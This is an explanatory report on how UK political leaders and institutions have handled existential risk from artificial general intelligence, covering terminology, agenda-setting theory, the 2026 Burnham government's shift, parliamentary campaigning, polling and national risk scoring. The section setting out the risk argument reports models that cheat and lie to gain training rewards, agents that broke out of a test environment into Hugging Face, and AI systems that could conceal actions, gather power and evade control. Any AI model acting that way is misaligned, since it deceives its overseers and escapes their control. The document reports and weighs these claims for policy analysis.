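# How UK political leaders and institutions handle existential risk from artificial general intelligence

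## The risk, the terms and the offices of British government

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that AI systems at least as capable as people could cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Some of the researchers who build AI systems think this could happen within years, while others consider it a remote possibility. The subject had little place in British policy before 2023, but on 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's directors believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could outpace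 people's ability to oversee and control it.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so people who disagree about when it will arrive may have different things in mind. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Campaigners for a ban often add to the definition that people cannot control it. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, for example, describes swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. This definition assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether people could control a superintelligence if they built one.

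Ministers and officials talk about frontier AI more often than AGI. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, used the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The models it covers therefore change as AI advances, and a model can be dangerous without being an AGI.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover, such as a pandemic that killed millions.

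Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It can be small and brief, for example if a program leaves its test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later. In a House of Lords exchange from January 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted AISI on the worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

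One route to that worst case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. Each round could be quicker than the last, and the people nominally in charge would understand less and less of the systems they were running.

### The argument, and the reasons to doubt it

Paul Christiano (2026) made the newest version of the argument in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argues that AI has begun to automate AI research, so capabilities will probably grow much faster within a year or two. This could produce billions of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that outperform the best humans at almost everything. Developers train these systems by reinforcement learning,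 which rewards high scores. The models increasingly cheat and lie to get those scores, and when developers penalise the cheating, some learn to cheat more cleverly. In September, Mint reported in *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* that he said such training could in theory produce agents that undermine human control, gather power and resources, and conceal what they are doing. If the agents were superintelligent, people could not take back control. His main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks an attempted takeover would unfold in almost the same way, except that these agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. He puts the odds of a takeover at roughly even if developers build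 as fast as they can.

Sceptics doubt several links in this chain. A 2023 UK government paper on scenarios for AI in 2030 found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat but noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and keep people from switching it off. The House of Lords Library calls the known pathways to loss of control theoretical, and their likelihood and impact uncertain. AISI's letter, as summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia, lists three things that could slow automated research: scarce computing power, a shortage of new training data, and the inability of current models to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Some of the sceptics' doubts have weakened. The UK government wrote in 2023 that AI agents struggled with most tasks and often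 got stuck in loops, but that offers little reassurance after the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The doubts about computing power and data remain more credible, as does the doubt that any AI system could hold on to critical infrastructure while people tried to take it back, though Christiano thinks that shutting one down would be harder than it sounds.

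### Why the risk is hard to govern

Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and about which outcomes are possible. Policy analysts call this deep uncertainty. Statisticians can forecast next year's road deaths closely enough for ministers to plan around the total, but even AI developers cannot reliably predict which new abilities a larger model will have, and users have often discovered them only after release.

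The risk also lacks a precedent. Engineers can use Britain's long flood records to estimate the size of a flood that has a one in a hundred chance of happening in any year, and build a wall to withstand it. No country has lost control of a superintelligence, and an extinction would leave no survivors to learn from it. Officials have theory, analogies and small incidents to go on, and must judge how much they can infer from a small incident about a large one.

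AI progress is also harder to recognise as an emergency than a terrorist bombing, which everyone recognises within minutes. It has come through a long series of product launches and research papers, none of which was the obvious moment to act.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the crisis management scholars Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call slow threats of this kind creeping crises. A creeping crisis threatens widely shared values or the systems that keep a society alive. It develops over time and from place to place, and precursor events foreshadow it. Political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities deal with it only partly or not well enough. The concept builds on a scheme that sorts crises by how fast they begin and end. The Cuban missile crisis began and ended quickly, while climate change is slow to do either and has no clear start or end date.

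In this account, attention to a threat does not necessarily grow as the threat does. In the United States, people died of AIDS for years before the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985 led the Reagan administration to begin treating the epidemic as a full-blown crisis. Early symptoms tend to look unrelated. Officials deal with one, attention fades, and the underlying problem keeps growing. Boin and colleagues add that the delay later damages institutions, because after a long build-up few people will accept that ministers could not have foreseen the crisis.

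British AI policy fits the pattern fairly well. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates British concern about catastrophic AI risk to around 2012, when the London company DeepMind began to produce impressive results. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Legislators and regulators worked on bias and data protection instead, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The government set up AISI and hosted the summit only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 alarmed people.

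Unlike an AI takeover, which is still a forecast, AIDS was already killing people while politicians ignored it. A minister cannot use the idea of a creeping crisis to judge in advance whether a string of incidents foreshadows a disaster or merely shows engineers finding and fixing faults.

### Is it still slow?

Boin and colleagues saw one advantage in a creeping crisis, the time it gives the authorities to act. Recent measurements put that in doubt. AISI tracks the length of the cyber-security tasks that AI can complete on its own. That length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models released since have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every eight months nearly triples the length in a year, while doubling every five months increases it more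 than fivefold.

The other measurement is relevant to recursive self-improvement. According to Inc. Russia's account of AISI's letter, Claude did most of the work on under 1% of research tasks at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in February 2026 and on 26% in August. Humans supervised that work, and the company had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

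Neither figure measures danger directly. Skill at cyber tasks does not show whether a system would resist correction, and much of the evidence on automated research comes from developers' internal assessments. Still, the trend makes it hard to believe that there are decades left to prepare. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the letter also warns that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun. If so, a government that waits for clear evidence will get it too late. Boin and colleagues allow that a crisis can creep for years and then erupt, so British institutions may have to prepare for both a slow build-up and a sudden emergency.

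### Who holds which office

The Prime Minister leads the government as long as the House of Commons supports it. He appoints and dismisses ministers and can create or abolish departments. He also chairs the Cabinet, the group of senior ministers that settles government policy. By convention, its members defend that policy in public or resign. Much of the detailed work goes to Cabinet committees, smaller groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. Burnham is creating one for AI and will chair it himself, as 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

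Departments have most of the money, staff and legal powers. A secretary of state usually heads each one and answers for it in Parliament. The Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, gets departments to work together and coordinates the response to national emergencies.

Parliament makes the law and scrutinises the government. Select committees, which are small cross-party groups of MPs or peers, take evidence, question ministers and publish reports. The government replies to these reports but need not follow their recommendations. In a published letter in September 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, questions the Prime Minister,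 and Burnham gave his warning there in November.

MPs outside the government can propose laws through private members' bills. Few of these pass, since the government controls most of the Commons' time, but they can put a subject on the record and test how much support it has. Miotti reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence. The case made for the bill in PoliticsHome is that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" and useless as a weapon to the country that built it.

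Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and at once dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, moving most of it into an enlarged business department, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works jointly for the business department and the Cabinet Office, according to ETV Bharat's *UK PM Burnham Promotes British Indian AI Minister to Cabinet Post* (2026). He attends Cabinet meetings but does not have the rank of a secretary of state. AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, signed the November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

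| Office | Holder in December 2026 | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Andy Burnham | Chairs the new AI Cabinet committee |
| Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds | Heads the department that absorbed most of the technology department |
| Minister for AI | Kanishka Narayan | Leads on AI across two departments |
| Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy | Oversees online harms and digital transformation |
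| Home Secretary | Shabana Mahmood | Answers for policing and for MI5, the domestic security service |
| Directors of AISI | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Run the testing of frontier models |
| Chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Dame Chi Onwurah | Questions ministers and companies |

### A test for the British state

In his 1995 book *Creating Public Value*, the Harvard public management scholar Mark Moore proposed a way to judge whether officeholders can deal with a problem. He wanted public managers to answer three questions before committing to a course of action. Is the aim worth pursuing? Where will the political authority and the money come from, and will they last? Does the organisation have the operational capacity to deliver the result, or can it build that capacity?

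All three answers have to hold at once, because excellent staff can do little after ministers lose interest, and a Prime Minister's backing doesn't help much if nobody in government knows how to stop a dangerous system.

Moore and Khagram (2004), in *On Creating Public Value*, use the term "authorizing environment" for everyone who can grant or withdraw authority and money, and those who influence them. For a British minister, that means the Prime Minister, the Treasury and Parliament, and the voters, newspapers and companies that influence them. These people want different things, and Moore and Khagram observe that elected representatives often leave the organisation to handle such conflicts as best it can. A body that must both help the AI industry grow and guard against its worst products has to manage such a conflict.

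They also point out that a public manager has no sales revenue to show that the work is worth its cost. This is harder still with prevention, because if no catastrophe comes, ministers cannot prove that their policy averted one, and their successors may conclude that the money was wasted.

Moore had the head of a single agency in mind. In Britain several departments, an institute and Parliament share the work on AI, so one body may hold the authority while another has the expertise. The following sections apply his three questions to the British state as a whole.

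## Why ministers take the risk up and why they drop it

In Britain, the political authority and money that Moore's second question covers depend on what the Prime Minister and a few senior colleagues focus on. Since 2021, that focus has shifted towards the risk from AGI, away from it and back again.

### How a subject gets onto the agenda

The standard account of political attention comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people in and around US health and transport policy to study why officials suddenly take up a subject they have ignored for years.

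Kingdon argues that three streams run through government more or less separately. The first is problems. A bad situation becomes a problem only when people decide that government should do something about it, usually because of a worrying statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme. The second is policies, the proposals that specialists refine among themselves for years, whether or not any minister is interested. The third is politics, which covers the public mood, pressure from organised interests and changes of government.

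A subject moves up the agenda when the three meet. Kingdon calls that moment a policy window, and he calls the people who wait for one with a proposal ready policy entrepreneurs. Some windows open without warning, after a disaster for example, and others open on a schedule, as with a budget. They rarely stay open long, because attention to the event fades, the minister leaves the post, or people feel that they have dealt with the matter once they have done something about it.

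Scientists, company heads, advisers and campaigners warn ministers about AGI, and incidents occasionally support their warnings. Ministers also have reasons to drop the issue. They want economic growth and hope for investment from AI companies, and they need to stay on good terms with Washington because most of the leading companies are American.

Ministers can add a sentence about a subject to a strategy with almost no effort. Other commitments are harder to make, because a Prime Minister's time is scarce, new money has to come from somewhere else, and a law takes up parliamentary time and makes enemies. Whether ministers make these harder commitments is a better sign of their priorities than how alarmed they sound.

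### What policymakers thought before ChatGPT

The most direct evidence of how people involved in policymaking see such risks comes from a small study that is now a few years old. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. They included civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society groups. All of them dealt with AI or biotechnology, but not all worked on catastrophic risks. Nathan and Hyams recruited them through trusted contacts and referrals, which gave access to some very senior people but did not produce a representative sample. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them and what obstacles they faced.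 Nathan and Hyams sorted the transcripts into four themes.

One response among interviewees was scepticism. They thought existing arrangements were inadequate and expected improvement only after a disaster. One person who had written AI policy was not sure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. In late 2019 a senior government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only once it was too late, much as the United States had rethought homeland security after 11 September 2001. When the interviewer raised a distant threat, some of those still working on day-to-day policy instead turned quickly to whatever they could fix with the tools they had.

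Under the second theme, realism, interviewees attributed the neglect to the incentives of states and officials. They said that governments put their own citizens first, and that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that may not come. One former government researcher said more simply that lawmakers are as short of time as a single parent with three jobs.

The third theme was influence. Several interviewees believed that one person could achieve a good deal by choosing the right words before political positions hardened. One described helping a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, a change that sent a significant amount of money to research on ethics. The interviewees disagreed about which words to use. One thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within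 a few years they could mention existential risk to a general without being taken for a "doomsday prepper".

The last theme was governance outside government, through codes of conduct, research funders and investors. Many interviewees had more hope for this than for governance by states, although one charity director warned that businesses might leave a place that imposed rules when others did not.

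Nathan and Hyams usefully distinguish two kinds of neglect. Sometimes an overloaded government overlooks a subject because nobody has put it in familiar terms, and better language or a permanent body can correct that. At other times the neglect comes from elections, economic competition or military rivalry, and reformers probably need broader support from politicians or voters. British ministers have neglected AGI in both ways, at different times. The sixteen interviews, spread across several countries, cannot show what British officials in general believed, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that they do.

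### One sentence in 2021, a summit in 2023

The National AI Strategy, which Boris Johnson's government published in September 2021, was mostly about investment, skills and getting businesses to use AI. In one sentence, ministers promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from those of people. The sentence looks like the kind of success that interviewees had described when discussing influence, a few words that someone who cared about the issue had got into an official document. But there had been no alarming event, few voters had heard of AGI, and the Prime Minister had other priorities. The government's response stayed at the low-commitment end of the scale for another 18 months.

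Ministers were still thinking mainly about growth when Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on AI on 29 March 2023. It set out a "pro-innovation" approach that left AI regulation to existing regulators. A week earlier, researchers and technology executives had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and afterwards Downing Street listed "existential threats" among the risks of AI for the first time. Six days later hundreds of scientists and executives, including the three company heads, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

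In June Sunak announced the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November. He chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new £100 million taskforce, which later became AISI. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* in April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In a speech on 26 October Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet and that he was in no rush to regulate.

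Kingdon's scheme explains the timing quite well. Between March and May the Prime Minister, his party and its majority stayed the same, so a change of government cannot explain the shift. The view of the problem changed, because ChatGPT had made AI progress visible and people with obvious expertise were saying publicly that it frightened them. The proposals at hand were cheap and quick: a small team of experts inside government and an international meeting. They also suited Sunak, who was looking for a role for Britain after Brexit. A law would have been slower and more contentious, and he did not introduce one.

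Kingdon's model fits less well on one point, because he expected problems and policies to come from largely separate groups of people. In 2023 the company heads who warned Sunak about their own products also promised his taskforce early access to their models. They helped both to define the problem and to make the government's preferred solution possible, so it is hard to tell how far the government set its own agenda.

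### Labour turns to growth

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The new Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, made a weaker version of the promise in his first King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans. On Kingdon's account, this should have been a good moment for a law, because the problem was recognised, the manifesto contained a proposal and the new government had a large majority.

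Starmer's government put growth first. In January 2025 he launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build data centres and spread the use of AI. A month later his technology secretary set out the new order of priorities in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Kyle said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He described AI as a once-in-a-generation chance to end a decade of slow growth and stagnant productivity, and said risk mattered partly because businesses would not buy technology they could not trust. He renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said its tests were neither a barrier to market access nor a block on innovation.

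In the same speech Kyle said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Those are stronger words than Sunak's assurance that nobody need lose sleep. Kyle kept the institute and gave it extra work on crime and on models that could help make chemical and biological weapons. Labour still believed in the risk, or at least did not say otherwise, but it stopped putting much political effort into it.

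According to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation on one by September 2025, when Liz Kendall succeeded Kyle. Three months later, in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a contributor to LabourList, a news site for Labour supporters, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. Kendall's department defended the delay by saying that regulators already covered AI, sector by sector, and could keep pace with it.

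Relations with Washington were one of those competing priorities. In February 2025, three days before Kyle spoke in Munich, the US Vice-President, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration, though Britain gave its own reasons. In December campaigners were still urging Starmer to resist American pressure against strict rules, City AM reported in *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. No public document shows that American pressure by itself stopped the bill. But the government was courting American investment, which gave it good reason to avoid a dispute with Washington over a risk that voters seldom mentioned.

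Unlike in 2021, the neglect was not accidental, since Kyle understood the argument about AGI well enough to make it himself. Growth and the American alliance offered ministers larger and earlier benefits, so better briefings would probably not have changed their priorities.

AISI outlasted the enthusiasm that had produced it, which may be the most important result of Sunak's turn to AI risk. It kept testing models while ministers talked about growth, and in 2026 it was able to warn the next Prime Minister.

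### What changed Burnham's mind

AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Andy Burnham in July 2026, according to a *Financial Times* passage quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Yet on his first full day as prime minister he brought Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, into Cabinet, prompting the reaction quoted in the title of Koopman (2026), *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet*. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who campaigns on superintelligence, took the appointment as a sign that he had made AI a priority.

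In November, Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in Cabinet and had not necessarily seen the need, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had done it, and that Narayan had raised everyone's understanding of the issues far above where it had been a few months earlier.

The remark is good evidence that attention can depend on an appointment. A junior minister can send papers to the Prime Minister's office, where they may not be read, while a minister who sits in Cabinet can raise the subject every week. Whoever persuaded Burnham in July made him more likely to listen in November. But Burnham has an interest in praising his own decision, and he gave no example of anything Narayan had taught him.

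Narayan was not alarmist about AI that autumn. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to him in September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September, promising to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but committing to none. On 1 October he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

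Burnham told the MPs on 30 November why he had changed his view. In the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he traces the change to preparations for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of that agenda, and in the conversations that followed he began to hear comments "from various quarters" that pointed to a need for a different stance. Byrne pressed him on whether the AI companies would accept his principles. In the longer transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there wanted governments to intervene. He also credited AISI and other national leaders.

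On Friday 27 November, somebody attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Investigators suspected from the attack's speed that the attackers had used AI tools. On Saturday Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. 10 Downing Street says he pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. He received AISI's letter on Sunday and read parts of it to the committee on Monday. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

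Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, quoted in The Week, thinks it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised", and that this reflects poorly on him. The order of events suggests his concern grew more gradually. Burnham made his G20 promise two months before the attack, and he called the company heads before the letter arrived. By then OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and Amodei had published a second essay on slowing frontier AI development, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* summarises. The attack and the letter probably explain why he spoke that Monday and so strongly, but they cannot explain why he had already reserved a place for AI on the G20 agenda.

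All three of Kingdon's streams were present. The summer's incidents and the cyber-attacks supplied the problem. Proposals were also ready. Byrne's committee had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier, and Byrne noted that it contained many of the principles Burnham announced. On the political side, a new Prime Minister had a summit to host. The G20 presidency is also one of Kingdon's scheduled windows. Sunak and Burnham had little else in common politically, but both took up the risk when they had an international role. Such a role lets a Prime Minister lead on AI without first fighting over legislation at home.

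The model is more useful for explaining these policy changes afterwards than for predicting them. Almost any policy change has a problem, a proposal and some politics behind it, but all three seemed to be present in July 2024 and no law followed. The model still helps identify which of the three is most likely to weaken. In 2026 that is the politics, because the summit will end and the Prime Minister will have other crises.

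Narayan's language changed along with Burnham's. Later that week a radio interviewer told him that the possibility of human extinction kept one expert awake at night, and asked whether he agreed. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, as quoted in LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He then turned to what he called the most chronic risk, that Britain would depend on technology built elsewhere, and said that long-term safety required building AI at home. His answer did not strictly contradict his October remark that Westminster was too gloomy, since he could believe both. But he moved from the risk of AI to the case for British AI within a single answer, which suggests that growth is still a high priority for the minister in charge of safety.

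The material results so far fall in the middle of the scale. Burnham chairs the new Cabinet committee himself and has put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda, where he hopes for an agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. According to 10 Downing Street, the new money covers tests of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it addresses loss of control. The bill that Downing Street promised to pass that week toughens cyber-security rules for essential services but does not regulate the development of frontier models.

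A dramatic event does not always draw attention to the risk that worries experts most. In the November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, people seem to have used AI to commit a crime, and nobody has suggested that an AI system escaped human control. The two dangers overlap, since a model that is good at breaking into computers would be harder to contain, but defences against hackers do not keep a superintelligence under control. A government could therefore respond energetically to the attack and do little to reduce the larger risk.

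### The campaign in Parliament

While ministers changed, ControlAI, a London non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, was trying to build support among MPs and peers. Miotti, whose definition of superintelligence appears above, runs it. Its main tool is a public statement that individual parliamentarians sign. In the passage LabourList quotes, signatories ask the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

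More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed by December 2025. Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, were among the leading names. City AM reports that they argued superintelligent AI could become the most dangerous technological development since nuclear weapons. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the latest published count, more than 125 UK lawmakers on 30 July 2026.

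Even if all the signatories sit at Westminster, they make up under a tenth of the members of the two Houses. Signing also doesn't mean supporting everything ControlAI wants. The quoted passage only holds Labour to a manifesto promise, and a signatory might back it out of worry about fraud or jobs. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, with guardrails, and serious investment in British AI. Someone who wanted a complete halt might find the investment hard to accept.

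The campaign fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur who prepares the ground before a policy window opens. A group of parliamentarians already knew the argument when the Hugging Face incident made the news that summer. Sobel, the MP behind the bill against superintelligence, was present on 30 November as a member of the Liaison Committee. It is much less clear whether ControlAI influenced Burnham. He named the companies, AISI and other leaders as his sources, and the guardrails he announced would keep humans in control of advanced AI but would not ban anyone from building it.

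### What voters want and what they vote on

Ministers also watch the polls, and YouGov polling reported by City AM in September 2025 gives them some reason to regulate AI. It found that 96% of people wanted audits of powerful AI systems, 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe ones, and 90% favoured approval before developers train frontier models. Nearly four in five supported a British AI regulator, and three-quarters wanted AISI to have statutory powers. The article does not give the sponsor, the sample or the wording of the questions. Figures above 90% are rare in politics, so probably either the questions mentioned no drawbacks or the pollster left out people who had no opinion. The results are weak evidence of what voters would accept if regulation reduced jobs or investment.

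The campaign group ControlAI paid for a similar YouGov survey in January 2025, and *Time* magazine reported the results. In it, 87% of respondents supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. The ban divided people more than the safety law did, even in a survey commissioned by a group campaigning for a ban. Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest on regulation.

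*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies with no such campaign. In it, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The questions covered everyday uses of AI, such as facial recognition and benefits decisions, not AGI. The results are still broadly in line with YouGov's, though the percentages are lower.

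Every month the polling firm Ipsos asks about 1,000 British adults to name the most important issue facing the country, and then any other important issues, without showing them a list. Through 2025 the most common answers were immigration, the economy and the health service, and far fewer people named AI. People who favour a rule on AI when a pollster describes it may not think of the subject unprompted.

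This explains much of Labour's delay. A minister who postpones a popular law on a subject that few people vote on loses almost nothing, but investors and the White House will certainly notice if a minister passes it, and may be annoyed. Events can change this calculation. Claimants who could not use the benefits website in November were directly affected by an AI-enabled attack. Andrew McDonald of Politico, also quoted by The Week, thinks such "scary AI stories" have made Downing Street feel it must show it has a grip on the issue. However, polls that ask only about "AI" cannot separate concern about hacked websites from concern about extinction.

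### The charge that extinction is a distraction

Some critics think ministers should never have put extinction near the top of the agenda. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point*, published just before the 2023 summit, opened with a remark from a discussion at the Conservative conference that "you have to say it's about life and death" to get people round the table. The article argued that AI was already changing people's jobs and that Sunak had overlooked the workplace. It said a summit about "god-like" AI would favour the largest technology companies and risk a "regulatory hijack", in which they shaped the rules and excluded workers and unions. More than 100 civil society groups and individuals made a similar complaint to Sunak in an open letter that week.

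Other critics focused on funding. Politico reported in September 2023 that several people around Sunak's AI policy had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has spent heavily on preventing extinction from AI. Most of its money came from a few technology fortunes. These critics believed a small group with unusual views had placed its people and ideas inside the British state. According to City AM, ControlAI's backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

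The funding is on record and is a good reason to check the group's claims against those of people who do not receive it, but it does not make the claims false. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on which modern AI rests, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The AI companies' reported lobbying also counts against the idea that they invented the threat to suit themselves. Miotti told City AM that AI companies were pressing governments to stall regulation, including some that said AI could destroy humanity. He too has an interest in the matter, but if he is right, the warnings have not stopped companies from fighting the rules that would follow from them.

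Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, to test whether talk of extinction reduces concern for present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read headlines about catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or the benefits of AI. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

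That answers the objection as far as public opinion goes. The critics have a better case when it comes to government, because ministers have limited time and institutes have limited staff. When Kyle renamed AISI, he stressed that its scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He was narrowing the work of the country's best-equipped AI body to the gravest dangers. Other regulators still had duties on discrimination and data protection, but they lacked AISI's staff and its access to unreleased models.

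Some remedies would serve both camps. If developers had to report incidents and let independent experts inspect their systems, as Burnham now proposes, a regulator could use the results against biased models as well as dangerous ones. The camps clash more over money, parliamentary time and who gets invited. In the days before his warning, Burnham consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Downing Street's announcement mentioned no call to a trade union.

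## How the government scores national risks, and what happens to AI

Ministers took up AI risk, dropped it and took it up again, but the government also has a standing process for comparing risks, which is supposed to run whatever is in the news. The process centres on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified ranking of acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current public version, covers 95 risks and scenarios. The government published it on 14 July 2026, six days before Burnham took office. AI has no score of its own because officials class it as a chronic risk, a lasting pressure that gradually weakens the country, and they assess chronic risks separately.

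### How a risk gets its score

Officials draw up a list of candidate risks by consulting experts in government, the devolved administrations, universities and industry. A lead government department then takes responsibility for each risk and assesses it, as the health department does for a pandemic, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

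The department next writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event after assessors have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they imagine an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population. They want a scenario demanding enough to test the country's plans and realistic enough to plan for, and do not intend it as a prediction.

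The department then estimates how likely that scenario is to occur at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and assessors use data, models and expert judgement. For terrorism, cyber attacks and other malicious acts, it is two years because these threats change faster, and assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. Both methods produce a percentage, which officials convert into a score from 1 to 5.

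Impact has a separate score, also from 1 to 5, so a risk can score high on one scale and low on the other. Assessors consider seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. They concentrate on harm inside the UK. The table shows the likelihood bands, which were the same in 2025 and 2026, beside some of the impact thresholds in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

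| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

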